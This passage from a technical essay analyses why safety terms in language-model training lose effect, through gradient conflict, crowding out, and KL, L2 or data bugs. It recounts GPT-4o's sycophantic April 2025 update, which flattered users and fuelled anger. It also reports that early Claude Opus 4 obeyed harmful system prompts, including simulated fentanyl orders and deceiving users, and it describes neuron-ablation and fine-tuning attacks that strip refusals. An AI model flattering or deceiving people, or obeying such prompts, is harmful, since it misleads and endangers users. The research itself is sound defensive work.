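Average accuracy on the sentiment task was 94.3% without protection and 93.7% with SafeGrad. At 25% harmful data, the model with mixed-in safety examples became steadily less safe during training, so its safety term was still present but outweighed.

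Surgery accounts for only part of SafeGrad's advantage. The method also replaces cross-entropy on refusals with a KL loss that makes the model imitate the original model's full distribution over next tokens. At 20% harmful data, the unsafe share was 4.4% with the KL loss and 11.7% with cross-entropy. The remaining gap, from 32.7% to 11.7%, may not be due to surgery alone either, because SafeGrad also gives safety examples more weight. It draws a separate safety batch at every step and gives it a weight of 1, whereas mixing 100 safety examples into 1,000 others gives them about 9% of the weight in the average loss.

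*NeuronGuard* (Gao, Quan and colleagues, 2026) provides a more direct test. The method defends against attackers who switch off the neurons that refusals depend on. During fine-tuning, it disables those neurons and trains the model to refuse without them, which spreads the ability to refuse across other neurons. When the safety and task gradients conflict, it projects one of them, chosen at random, and leaves the other unchanged.

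In the two-vector example, the choice makes a large difference.

| Update | Combined gradient | Change in safety loss | Change in task loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task gradient alone | (3, −2) | +4$\eta$ | −13$\eta$ |
| Plain sum | (3, 0) | 0 | −9$\eta$ |
| Sum after projecting the task gradient | (3, 2) | −4$\eta$ | −5$\eta$ |
| Sum after projecting the safety gradient | (3.92, −0.62) | +1.23$\eta$ | −13$\eta$ |

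SafeGrad always uses the third row. NeuronGuard alternates at random between the third and the fourth, and the safety loss rises in the fourth. Gao and colleagues write that their update keeps the two objectives from opposing each other, but this holds at most on average, because the unprojected task gradient still pushes against safety. Over many steps, the example does better than the plain sum, with an average safety change of about −1.4$\eta$ for the same task progress.

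Removing the projection reduced the Llama-3.1-8B model's accuracy on the sentiment task from 0.92 to 0.59, close to guessing, and raised the success rate of the neuron attack from 0.04 to 0.80. Projecting both gradients at every conflict gave an accuracy of 0.66 and an attack success rate of 0.22. These are averages over ten random seeds, so the projection clearly matters in this method. But if one objective had simply outweighed the other, the model should have stayed good at either the task or resisting the attack. Without the projection it became much worse at both, which looks more like unstable training than the cancellation in the example.

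### Conflicts in individual attention heads

A single cosine for the whole model can hide strong conflicts in some components behind agreement in others. Cai, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Utility Conflicts Are Not Global*, look for conflicts in each attention head, one of the many small units through which a model draws on earlier parts of the text. Their method, CAST, gives head $h$ the score

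$$C(h) = \frac{1-\cos\big(g_{\text{safe}}(h),\, g_{\text{util}}(h)\big)}{2}\;\exp\big(\tilde H_{\text{gen}}(h) - \tilde H_{\text{safe}}(h)\big)$$

The fraction measures how far the head's safety gradient points away from its gradient on general-knowledge questions. It is 0 if the two gradients point in the same direction and 1 if they point in opposite directions. The exponential compares how much the head matters for general ability with how much it matters for safety. To measure this, CAST disables each head, records how much accuracy and refusals change, and ranks the heads from 0 to 1 on each measure. Suppose two heads both have a cosine of −0.5 between their gradients, which makes the fraction 0.75. If one ranks 0.9 for general ability and 0.1 for safety, it scores 1.67. If the other has those ranks reversed, it scores 0.34.

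Cai and colleagues then trained three models on 10,000 safety examples, updating only a quarter of the heads at a time. Each cell in the table gives average general ability, then average resistance to harmful requests, both in percent.

| Heads trained | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.1 / 67.2 | 76.9 / 57.3 | 35.5 / 50.1 |
| All | 36.8 / 90.6 | 49.9 / 88.7 | 26.1 / 73.0 |
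| Random quarter | 57.8 / 94.4 | 70.5 / 78.6 | 30.9 / 66.1 |
| Highest-scoring quarter | 56.0 / 91.8 | 54.8 / 77.3 | 19.3 / 70.2 |
| Lowest-scoring quarter | 61.3 / 92.6 | 73.3 / 81.5 | 32.5 / 65.1 |

Much of the gain over training every head comes from training fewer of them, since training a random quarter also works well. The map helps most by identifying heads to avoid. Training the highest-scoring quarter reduced general ability by 16 points more than training a random quarter in Qwen, and by 12 points more in Mistral. The lowest-scoring quarter beat the random one by only 2 to 4 points in all three models. Cai and colleagues report that the scores predict the loss of ability with correlations of 0.73 to 0.95, but each correlation is calculated from only four groups of heads.

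CAST is designed to protect general ability from safety training, the reverse of SafeGrad's goal. In its experiments, Cai and colleagues trained all heads with PCGrad, an earlier projection method, using gradients from general-knowledge questions as the reference. General ability was far higher than with ordinary training in all three models. But the improvement in safety shrank from 31 points to 20 in Qwen and from 23 to 9 in Mistral, though it barely changed in Llama. A projection that protects general ability can thus remove much of a safety term's effect, even though the term's weight and data are unchanged.

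The conflict map also covers only the query weights, one of several sets of parameters in each head. CAST computes it once, before training, so it would miss conflicts that develop later.

### A correction that respects the weights

Projection is meant to eliminate conflicts between gradients. Conflict-averse gradient descent instead starts from the weighted sum $g_0$ and adds a correction, limited in length, that helps whichever objective would improve least. In the two-vector example with weights of 0.5, $g_0$ is (1.5, 0). Limiting the correction to 0.4 times the length of $g_0$ makes it (0, 0.6), and the safety loss starts falling again.

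Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives*, adapt this method to preference pairs and call the result RACO. They found that the ordinary correction often favored the objective to which the developer had given the smaller weight. RACO prevents this with a clipping step:

1. It computes one DPO loss and gradient $g_i$ for each objective, and the weighted sum $g_0 = \sum_i w_i g_i$.
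2. It solves a small optimization problem for the coefficients $p_i$ of the correction.
3. It caps each coefficient at the developer's weight, $\tilde p_i = \min(p_i, w_i)$.
4. It updates the model with

$$G_0 = g_0 + c\,\|g_0\|\,\frac{\sum_i \tilde p_i g_i}{\big\|\sum_i \tilde p_i g_i\big\|}$$

where $c$ is below 1 and limits the correction. Suppose helpfulness has a weight of 0.8 and safety 0.2, and the coefficients come out as 0.3 and 0.7. Clipping reduces them to 0.3 and 0.2, so safety's share of the correction falls from 70% to 40%. That is what the developer asked for, but it also means that a safety objective with a small weight gets less help when it is losing.

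Chen and colleagues prove that their method converges to points where $g_0$ is zero and no small step lowers every loss at once. When $g_0$ is zero, the weighted gradients cancel, so the safety term has stalled by definition unless each gradient is itself zero. A safety term that stalls at the end of a run may therefore just reflect the balance set by the weights. If the result isn't safe enough, the developer has to change the weights or the data, because a better optimizer will stop at a similar point.

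Preference pairs with opposite labels show this most clearly. In Chen and colleagues' summarization data, the better summary was also the longer one in 60% of the pairs, so the objectives of quality and brevity ranked the two responses in opposite orders. For one such pair, the two DPO gradients point in exactly opposite directions, and no update can serve both. Setting their weighted sum to zero gives

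$$\beta m = \ln\frac{w_1}{w_2}$$

where $m$ is the margin in favor of the response that objective 1 prefers. With equal weights, the margin stays at zero and the pair teaches the model nothing. If objective 1 is safety, with a weight of 0.2 against 0.8, $\beta m$ settles at about −1.4, so training on that pair favors the harmful response.

RACO's safety tests used pairs with separate labels for helpfulness and harmlessness. GPT-5.1 compared the trained models' responses with those from two other methods, giving priority to harmlessness. With a helpfulness weight of 0.8, RACO won between 53% and 77% of the comparisons, depending on the model and the other method. With equal weights, it won between 47% and 71%. When harmlessness had the larger weight, RACO's responses were slightly less harmless than the other methods' but considerably more helpful. In the summarization experiments, clipping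 helped most when the weights were far apart and made little difference when they were equal.

### When safe and harmful responses share a gradient

Cancellation can also occur inside a single safety term. DPO tries to raise the probability of a safe response $y_s$ and lower that of a harmful one $y_h$, but the two responses depend on the same parameters. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, call the result gradient entanglement. Let $u_s$ and $u_h$ be the gradients of the two log-probabilities. After one small step,

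$$\Delta\log\pi(y_s) \approx C\big(\|u_s\|^2 - \langle u_s,u_h\rangle\big), \qquad \Delta\log\pi(y_h) \approx C\big(\langle u_s,u_h\rangle - \|u_h\|^2\big)$$

where $C$ is positive and includes the learning rate and DPO's saturation factor. Here a large positive inner product causes the trouble, because DPO pushes the two responses in opposite directions.

| $\lVert u_s\rVert^2$ | $\lVert u_h\rVert^2$ | $\langle u_s,u_h\rangle$ | Safe response | Harmful response | Margin |
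|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 1.5 | +2.5$C$ | −2.5$C$ | +5$C$ |
| 1 | 4 | 1.5 | −0.5$C$ | −2.5$C$ | +2$C$ |
| 4 | 1 | 1.5 | +2.5$C$ | +0.5$C$ | +2$C$ |

The margin grows in every row, so the loss falls and the loss curve looks healthy even though the safe response becomes less likely in the second row and the harmful one becomes more likely in the third. Entanglement could therefore cause the kind of drop in safe responses that saturation can't.

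Yuan and colleagues argue that the inner product is large when the two responses have many tokens in common. They tested this by training GPT-2 small to label the sentiment of short messages. When the responses were single words, "Positive" and "Negative", the probability of the correct one rose. When the same phrase followed both words, the probability of the correct response fell, and it fell further when the shared phrase was longer. The gradients opposed each other at the word that differed and were nearly the same at some of the shared words.

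The same joint movement occurred with DPO on a summarization dataset, where the probabilities of the preferred and rejected summaries both tended to decrease. Losses with an extra term that directly rewards the preferred response avoided this. None of these experiments involved safety. Entanglement may be mild between a short refusal and a detailed harmful answer, because they have few words in common. It is a greater risk if the safe response is a lightly edited version of the harmful one.

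### Safety can collapse without measured conflict

If fine-tuning damaged safety mainly through conflict, data with little conflict should do little damage. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this prediction in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, using three versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct: the original, one further trained on 256 safety examples, and one further trained on about 10,000. They fine-tuned each on only 100 harmless examples from Alpaca, a general instruction dataset, with no safety term in the loss.

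Two methods from earlier research were used to choose low-conflict examples. One compares each example's gradient with the gradient from a set of harmful examples and keeps the examples whose gradients are least similar to it. The table shows how often the models then complied with harmful requests from HEx-PHI.

| Version of the model | Before fine-tuning | Low conflict with harmful-data gradient | Low conflict, other method | Random examples |
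|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 6.2% | 52.7% | 66.7% | 76.2% |
| 256 safety examples | 0% | 54.2% | 61.8% | 83.0% |
| 10,000 safety examples | 0% | 54.6% | 70.6% | 63.4% |

Choosing low-conflict examples reduced the damage in five of six comparisons, by 9 to 29 points. In the sixth, they did 7 points more damage than random ones. That difference may be partly noise, since Guo and colleagues report 59.6% instead of 63.4% for another run of the same model on 100 Alpaca examples. Even in the best case, more than half of the attacks succeeded.

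Guo and colleagues conclude that conflict affects how severe the collapse is but isn't necessary for it. Their results support this only for conflict as these two methods measure it, and don't rule out that the safety and task gradients opposed each other at some point. The method based on harmful examples measures similarity to harmful data, not opposition to a safety loss. The conflict can also change as the weights change during training, which ran for about 25 updates.

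There is also a mathematical reason to expect little warning from the gradients. Without a safety term in the loss, the change in the safety loss after one step is

$$\Delta L_{\text{safe}} \approx -\eta\,\langle g_{\text{safe}}, g_{\text{task}}\rangle + \tfrac{1}{2}\eta^2\, g_{\text{task}}^{\top} H\, g_{\text{task}}$$

where the matrix $H$ describes how the safety loss curves. If the model already refuses reliably, $g_{\text{safe}}$ is close to zero, and so is the inner product, whatever the task gradient's direction. The cosine can still take any value, but it is computed from a tiny gradient and may be mostly noise. The curvature then decides what happens. A model at the bottom of a narrow valley can leave it in almost any direction.

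Guo and colleagues favor this kind of explanation. They found that after fine-tuning, a measure of curvature in part of the last layer rose 11.2-fold for refusals, compared with 1.2-fold for science questions. When they copied the last layer's output from the safe model into the damaged one, the damaged model regained 96.9% of its preference for refusal words. The second result is weaker evidence than it seems, because the last layer's output almost directly determines the next word.

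The size of the updates mattered. Updating all parameters on random examples also lowered the original model's MMLU score from 68.6% to 55.0%, so these runs affected much more than refusals. When Guo and colleagues used LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters, the attack success rate was only 2.4% after 100 examples but rose to 44.8% after 5,000.

A developer can therefore treat a strong conflict as a useful warning but can take little reassurance from its absence. The inner product is more informative than the cosine because it accounts for the gradients' lengths, but a developer should still check a value near zero against actual refusals. These experiments also don't show how much a safety term would have helped. Ten safety examples after the fine-tuning brought attack success back to 0%, which suggests that even a small term might have prevented the collapse.

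### Crowding out by gradient size

Other objectives can also outweigh a safety term without opposing it. (An earlier section described the case where another reward has a larger spread.) In plain gradient descent, a task gradient at right angles to the safety gradient has no first-order effect on the safety loss, however large it is. But most training code doesn't use plain gradient descent, and usually limits the norm of the combined gradient, often to 1, by shrinking the whole vector, including the safety component.

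In the earlier example of a task gradient with norm 10 and a safety gradient with norm 0.5, at right angles, the code would divide both gradients by about 10. The safety loss would then fall by $0.025\eta$ per step instead of $0.25\eta$. Adam has a similar effect on individual parameters. It divides each parameter's step by the recent size of its gradient, so a parameter with large task gradients moves less in response to the same safety gradient.

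Researchers who train neural networks to solve physics problems have seen this imbalance too. A physics-informed network has one loss term for violating a differential equation and another for wrong values at the boundary of the region. In *Understanding and Mitigating Gradient Pathologies in Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2020), Sifan Wang, Yujun Teng and Paris Perdikaris plotted histograms of each term's gradients in each layer. The boundary term's gradients clustered near zero, while the equation term's were much larger. The network learned to satisfy the equation but fitted the boundary poorly. Since many functions can satisfy the same equation, it could end up with the wrong one.

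Their remedy adjusts the boundary term's weight during training according to how large the equation term's gradients are relative to its own. If this rule were applied to a safety term, it would also raise the weight sharply once the term was satisfied, because the gradient would be small then too, and this would magnify whatever noise remained. The plots are easier to transfer, because they show an imbalance that isn't visible in the total loss.

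Crowding out can also damage the model that scores responses for safety, before that model is used to train another. The cost model in *Safe RLHF* learns from labels that mark each response as safe or unsafe, and from comparisons that identify the more harmful of two responses. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* points out that $k$ responses to a prompt provide only $k$ labels but $k(k-1)/2$ possible comparisons.

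| Responses | Labels | Comparisons | Comparisons per label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 2 |
| 10 | 10 | 45 | 4.5 |
| 20 | 20 | 190 | 9.5 |

Suppose a cost model, where positive scores mean unsafe, initially scores five safe responses at zero. If the loss simply adds up every label and comparison, each one pushes on a score with a strength of 0.5. The least safe response is ranked less safe in all four of its comparisons, so they push its score up with a total strength of 2, while its label pushes it down with a strength of 0.5. Training therefore starts by moving a safe response's score toward "unsafe". With only two responses, the two pushes on the less safe one are equal, so its score stalls.

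This imbalance need not last, because a sufficiently flexible cost model may eventually satisfy both kinds of data by giving all five responses negative scores in the right order. The argument also depends on having many responses per prompt, but *Certifiable Safe RLHF* describes the original method as using pairs, which gives one comparison for every two labels. The paper offers another explanation for the high costs of safe responses, that the cost model reacts to keywords. In one example, the model gave a cost of 0.80 to a response that told a novelist to have the character call a locksmith. The ranking imbalance is therefore a plausible but unestablished cause of the false alarms described earlier.

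### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case in which new training signals may have outweighed an existing one is OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The update, which OpenAI finished releasing on April 25, made the model noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt late on April 27 and began restoring the previous version the next day.

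According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes, including ones involving user feedback, memory and fresher data, that had each looked beneficial when tested alone. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of responses. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

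Weakening that signal would not by itself make a model flatter people, so something else in training had to favor flattery. OpenAI names user ratings as a likely candidate, since they sometimes favor more agreeable responses. The case may therefore combine crowding out with direct conflict. The primary signal was probably still present and active, but no longer strong enough to offset the new incentive.

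Most checks before the release looked good. OpenAI's offline evaluations, including those of the model's behavior, were generally positive, and users seemed to like the new version in A/B tests, which gave it to a small share of them. The A/B results were weak evidence of good behavior because the tests relied partly on the same kind of thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback that the update had added to training. A model that had learned to please its raters would do well in both training and the tests.

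The exception was the hands-on testing, in which some expert testers said the model's behavior felt slightly off, though their concerns were mainly about tone and style. None of the evaluations that OpenAI used to approve releases specifically tracked sycophancy. The company released the update based on the user tests. It later called this the wrong decision and said it would add sycophancy evaluations to its release process.

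OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and gives few details that would let anyone check it. It doesn't report the reward weights, the primary signal's influence before and after the update, or an estimate of how much each change contributed. It also doesn't say how the training code combined or normalized the rewards, so the primary signal could have lost influence because of the weights, differences in the rewards' spread, or opposing gradients.

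Testing each change alone could easily have missed the problem, because several changes together can weaken a safety signal far more than any one of them does. In a hypothetical case, a primary reward has a strength of 1 and a developer adds three new rewards with a strength of 0.3 each. Any one of them alone would leave the primary reward with 77% of the total, but all three together leave it with 53%.

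## Safety terms that never take effect because of errors in code, data or mathematics

The safety terms in the preceding sections lost their gradient as training went on or competed with something stronger. An error in code, data or mathematics can also leave a term without effect from the first step. Its weight is in the configuration and its logged value may even be accurate, but the updates don't move the model toward the behavior the term was meant to produce.

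### A KL penalty that averages to zero

The KL penalty is the best-studied case. To estimate it, the code samples a response $y$ from the model being trained and computes the log-ratio (leaving the prompt out of the notation):

$$k_1(y) = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

The average of $k_1$ over many responses is the KL divergence, so a chart of it is accurate. It seems natural to add $\beta k_1$ to the loss and let the software differentiate it. But Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, show that the resulting gradient is zero on average. The proof takes three lines:

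$$\begin{aligned}
\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}[\nabla k_1(y)] &= \sum_y \pi_\theta(y)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y) \\
&= \sum_y \nabla\pi_\theta(y) \\
&= \nabla \sum_y \pi_\theta(y) = \nabla 1 = 0
\end{aligned}$$

The reference model drops out of the first line because its parameters are fixed. The second line uses $\nabla\log\pi = \nabla\pi/\pi$, and the third holds because probabilities always sum to 1.

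The mistake is to treat the sampled responses as fixed data. A change in the parameters alters the log-ratio of each response, but it also alters how often the model produces that response. The full gradient has a part for each effect:

$$\nabla D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}[\nabla k_1(y)] + \mathbb{E}[k_1(y)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y)]$$

The first part is zero, so the second is the entire gradient. Differentiating $k_1$ in the loss produces only the first.

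### What the other estimates optimize

Two other common estimates are the squared estimate, $k_2 = \tfrac12 k_1^2$, and the variance-reduced estimate, $k_3 = \rho - 1 + k_1$, where $\rho = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)/\pi_\theta(y)$. Since $\rho$ averages to 1, adding $\rho - 1$ to $k_1$ doesn't change the average, and it usually makes the estimate less noisy.

Suppose a model can only refuse or comply with a harmful request. The reference model refuses 90% of the time, but the trained model has drifted to 50%. The table shows the gradient the code gets by differentiating each estimate with respect to the log-odds of refusing. A negative gradient makes refusals more likely.

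| Estimate in the loss | Average value | Gradient if the model refuses | Gradient if it complies | Average gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-ratio, $k_1$ | 0.511 | +0.500 | −0.500 | 0 |
| Squared, $k_2$ | 0.734 | −0.294 | −0.805 | −0.549 |
| Variance-reduced, $k_3$ | 0.511 | −0.400 | −0.400 | −0.400 |
| True KL divergence | 0.511 | | | −0.549 |

The log-ratio gives the right KL value but no gradient, so an accurate KL chart does not show whether the penalty works. The squared estimate gives exactly the right gradient, even though its value is wrong.

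The variance-reduced estimate does restrain the model, but Tang and Munos prove that its gradient is that of $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$, which has the two models in the opposite order. (They call this the reverse KL; other researchers call it the forward KL.) They describe the restraint as incidental because it comes entirely from the term added to reduce noise. Multiplying that term by a constant $\lambda$ leaves the average value of the estimate correct but multiplies its average gradient by $\lambda$, so two runs could log the same KL under penalties of very different strength.

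The order matters for safety when the reference model almost never gives a harmful answer, because the variance-reduced penalty pushes almost equally hard against a response the reference rarely gave and one it practically never gave. Suppose the trained model complies with harmful requests 10% of the time. If the reference complied 0.1% of the time, the intended penalty pushes against complying with a strength of 0.42, and the variance-reduced penalty with a strength of 0.10. If the reference complied 0.001% of the time, the strength of the intended penalty doubles to 0.84, while that of the variance-reduced penalty stays at 0.10.

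### Which implementations are right

The log-ratio works if the code subtracts it from the reward instead of adding it to the loss. The model then receives a lower reward for responses to which it assigns a higher probability than the reference does, and the ordinary reinforcement learning update supplies the missing gradient. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) work out the result for each placement in *A Comedy of Estimators*, assuming that the responses come from the current version of the model.

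| Placement | Log-ratio | Variance-reduced |
|---|---|---|
| In the reward | Correct | Wrong |
| In the loss | Zero on average | Gradient of the opposite KL at each token |
| In both | Correct | Correct |

Using the variance-reduced estimate in the reward can be worse than having no penalty at all. If the trained model in the example drifts further and refuses only 10% of the time, the penalty is 5.8 for refusing and 1.3 for complying, because the estimate is large whenever the two models assign very different probabilities to a response, regardless of which probability is higher. Training with this penalty makes refusals even rarer. The log-ratio instead gives a penalty of 2.2 for complying and a bonus of 2.2 for refusing.

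A developer who wants the penalty in the loss can either use the squared estimate or multiply $\log\pi_\theta(y)$ by the log-ratio, treating the log-ratio as a constant when differentiating. Both give the same gradient.

Most code, however, applies these formulas token by token, so even the correct loss captures only part of the gradient. An early token affects how far the rest of the response drifts, but a token-level loss penalizes it only for its own log-ratio. If the first few words determine whether the model refuses, the loss omits much of the penalty that should apply to them. Tang and Munos avoid this by penalizing each token for the sum of the log-ratios from that token to the end.

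For many developers, the choice comes down to a setting. Shah and colleagues list the ones that select the log-ratio in the reward:

- VeRL: `algorithm.use_kl_in_reward=True` and `algorithm.kl_penalty="kl"`
- OpenRLHF: the `k1` estimator, with `use_kl_loss` left unset
- SkyRL: `trainer.algorithm.kl_estimator_type="k1"` and `trainer.algorithm.use_kl_in_reward=True`

GRPO normalizes rewards within each group, including any penalty in them, so the same $\beta$ can have a different strength in the reward than in the loss.

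### Experiments with faulty KL penalties

Tang and Munos first tested the estimates on a toy model with 100 possible outputs, using four samples per update. They started the model away from its reference and trained it on the penalty alone. With the log-ratio in the loss, the KL divergence rose, probably because the updates were random noise. The variance-reduced estimate lowered the divergence, but more slowly than the correct gradient.

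Tang and Munos then trained Llama 3.1 8B on 7,500 mathematics prompts. With the log-ratio in the loss, the model drifted furthest from the reference for a given reward, whatever the value of $\beta$. The variance-reduced and correct versions performed about equally. They suggest that the model stayed so close to the reference that the order of the two models in the KL made little difference.

A second experiment tested models that are far apart by training the 8B model to match a 70B model using only a KL loss. The variance-reduced token-level loss did little to reduce the intended KL. The correct token-level loss lowered it, and the versions that accounted for later tokens lowered it faster. An unsafe drift in a long training run could resemble this case, though Tang and Munos leave long runs to future work.

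Shah and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics problems, with five responses per prompt and $\beta$ set to 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 or 1.

| Estimate and placement | Result |
|---|---|
| Log-ratio in the reward | Stable, with the best test scores |
| Log-ratio in the loss | Llama unstable at every $\beta$ except 0.1; Qwen unstable at some values |
| Variance-reduced in the reward | Partial or complete collapse at every $\beta$ |
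| Variance-reduced in the loss | Stable, with lower test scores |

Where Qwen stayed stable with the log-ratio in the loss, it performed about as well as it did with no penalty, as the proof predicts. The instability elsewhere is consistent with a term that only adds noise, since a larger $\beta$ also amplifies the noise.

At $\beta = 0.05$, Qwen scored higher with the log-ratio in the reward than with the variance-reduced estimate in the loss. The average relative gain was 6.21% on mathematics tests and 19.06% on college science questions. For Llama, the gains were 15.94% and 3.65%. Shah and colleagues also measured entropy and the opposite KL in Qwen but could not use them to explain the difference in scores.

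The clearest sign that a faulty penalty amounts to no penalty came when Shah and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 on arithmetic puzzles, using responses from versions of the model several updates old. Training was unstable without a KL penalty and equally unstable with the log-ratio in the loss. It was stable with either the log-ratio in the reward or the variance-reduced estimate in the loss.

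None of these experiments measured refusals or harmful answers, so they show which penalties restrain a model but not how much safety each preserves. In both stable configurations, a smaller $\beta$ gave higher task scores, and on a code-reasoning task the model did best with no penalty at all, so a developer who picks the run with the best task score could pick one whose penalty does nothing.

### Why one batch doesn't reveal the fault

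With the log-ratio in the loss, a single batch almost always has a nonzero gradient. In the example of a model that refuses half the time, each response contributes +0.5 or −0.5, and the average over a batch of four is typically about 0.25 in size. The gradient approaches zero only when averaged over many batches, and the typical size of that average shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of batches.

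| Batches averaged | Typical size with the faulty penalty | Average with the correct penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.55 ± 0.13 |
| 100 | 0.025 | 0.55 ± 0.013 |
| 10,000 | 0.0025 | 0.55 ± 0.001 |

The developer has to keep the model's parameters fixed and average the gradient vectors before taking the norm. Averaging the norms of the separate batches' gradients would give about the same positive number no matter how many batches were included.

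A KL curve that levels off is also weak evidence that a KL penalty is constraining the model. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 10* shows a GRPO run on the OLMo-2-7B model in which the KL from the reference rises and then fluctuates, and describes this shape as healthy, although the run had $\beta = 0$ and therefore no active KL penalty.

A quicker test is to repeat Tang and Munos's first experiment on the actual training code. The developer takes a checkpoint that has already drifted, switches off the reward and trains on the penalty alone for a few dozen steps. If the KL doesn't fall, the penalty is broken. This test can't distinguish the intended KL from the opposite one, because both reach their minimum when the two models match. To distinguish them, the developer can run the code on the two-response example and check whether the average gradient is −0.549 or −0.400.

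### An L2 penalty that changes only the learning rate

A penalty can also have a large, steady gradient without serving its purpose. The standard example, which predates language-model training, is the L2 penalty. It adds $\lambda\|w\|^2$ to the loss to keep a network's weights $w$ small, on the theory that smaller weights make a simpler function that generalizes better. Many networks also contain normalization layers, which rescale the signals inside the network to a standard spread. If every weight feeding such a layer doubles, the layer cancels the doubling.

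van Laarhoven (2017), in *L2 Regularization versus Batch and Weight Normalization*, draws the consequence. If $L(\alpha w) = L(w)$ for any positive $\alpha$, training can shrink the weights and lower the penalty without changing what the network computes. Differentiating that equation in two ways shows what the penalty does instead:

$$w\cdot\nabla L(w) = 0, \qquad \nabla L(\alpha w) = \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\nabla L(w)$$

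By the first result, the task gradient is always at right angles to $w$, while the penalty's gradient, $2\lambda w$, points along it. The penalty therefore changes only the length of $w$, which has no effect on the output. By the second, smaller weights have larger task gradients. The same step also turns a short vector further than a long one, so the effective learning rate is

$$\eta_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\eta}{\|w\|^2}$$

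Halving the weights quadruples it. (With Adam, the effective rate only doubles.)

To test this, van Laarhoven trained a small image classifier with normalization on CIFAR-10, a standard set of labeled pictures. Test error was roughly the same for all combinations of learning rate and penalty that gave the same effective learning rate. When the code reset the weights to length 1 after each update, the strength of the penalty made almost no difference, except at very high values.

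This penalty counts as active under the definition used so far, because removing it would change the updates. Without it, the weights can keep growing until learning nearly stops. A monitor that measured its gradient, even averaged over many batches, would indicate that the term was working. The same problem could affect a safety penalty on the size of an internal signal linked to harmful behavior. If a normalization layer follows, the model could satisfy the penalty by shrinking all its signals together, and the harmful one would leave the layer as strong as before. A developer can check for this by scaling the penalized quantity by hand and seeing whether the model's output changes.

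### The dataset missing from Claude Opus 4's training

Supervised safety training can fail more simply, if the data never reaches the model. Anthropic found such an omission before it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. The omission caused, or at least contributed to, a problem that Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) describes as the most concerning issue found in testing.

The system prompt is the set of instructions that a developer places at the start of every conversation. Early versions of Claude Opus 4 often obeyed system prompts that asked for harmful behavior. When told to act as a shopping assistant for the dark web, the model placed simulated orders for fentanyl and stolen identity data and searched for weapons-grade nuclear material. In another test, early versions complied in almost every case when system prompts set them up to deceive an app's own users, for example by selling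 them sham medical products.

While investigating this behavior, Anthropic found that it had mistakenly left out the only fine-tuning dataset that contained harmful system prompts. It doesn't think the omission was the sole cause, and fixing the problem took several changes to its alignment training. Anthropic doesn't report a run in which it restored only the dataset, so the size of the omission's effect is unknown. In the deceptive-app test, the final model's compliance fell back to the much lower level of earlier Claude models.

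No training curve could have revealed the omission, because a dataset that isn't loaded has no loss to plot. Tests on ordinary harmful requests might have missed it too, because the model normally had a strong aversion to harmful uses, which the dark-web prompt completely overrode, according to the system card. Anthropic found the problem because its testers tried the situation that the missing data covered.

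A check requiring much less work would have detected the omission itself. The training code can count the examples it has used from each dataset and compare the counts with the planned mixture. A count of zero for the only dataset on harmful system prompts would be noticeable within the first few hundred steps. The count has to come from the batches the model trains on, because a later filter can remove a dataset that the configuration file lists.

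### The ratio error in TRL

Some errors leave a safety term active but distort it. Bajaj describes one in TRL, Hugging Face's widely used reinforcement learning library, which involved a correction to the KL penalty. When responses come from a slightly older version of the model, the code can multiply each token's KL estimate by a ratio. The ratio compares the token's probability under the current model with its probability under the version that wrote the response. (Bajaj's formula has the reference model in place of that older version, which isn't the usual form of this correction.)

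According to Bajaj, one of TRL's settings caused the code to apply a response's average ratio to every token. Suppose a response has two tokens with ratios of 0.5 and 1.5 and KL estimates of 0.20 and 0.02. The corrected penalty is $0.5(0.20) + 1.5(0.02) = 0.13$. With the average ratio of 1, it is 0.22. The penalty still restrains the model, but with the wrong strength at each token.

Bajaj reports that the loss and reward looked normal and that a contributor found the error by comparing the code with DeepSeek's published specification. There are no measurements of how much the error changed any model. Developers don't seem to agree on what the code should do. The developers of Liger-Kernel, a library with faster versions of the same losses, treated a shared ratio as correct when this setting was on and changed their code to match TRL's.

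Bajaj argues that no measurement during training could have exposed the error without an outside specification, but a unit test could have, because the two-token calculation above gives a different answer for each version. The test needs unequal ratios, because when the responses come from the current model, every ratio is 1 and the two versions agree. A test of only that simplest configuration would miss the error.

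Comparing two implementations on the same data is another way to find such errors. *Add vLLM importance sampling ratio support for GRPO loss* (yukiu00, 2026) fixed a case in which Liger-Kernel silently ignored a different ratio, which corrects for a mismatch between the program that generates responses and the one that trains on them. The gradient norm was about 100 times larger than with TRL's own code. A developer who saw only one of the two norms would have had little reason to suspect an error. If the training code then capped the norm of the combined gradient at a fixed value, the gradient from any separate safety term in the same step would have shrunk too.

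### Detached, masked, constant and rounded-away signals

The remaining faults are simpler, and each can silence a safety term completely.

A detached safety term has no gradient connection to the model's parameters. This happens if the code converts a tensor to an ordinary number before computing the loss, or computes the term inside a block that switches off gradient tracking. PyTorch, the most common training framework, raises an error if the code asks for the gradient of a fully detached loss, but not if the code first adds that loss to a working task loss, because the sum still has a gradient. The total loss then includes the safety term's correct value, but the term contributes nothing to the update.

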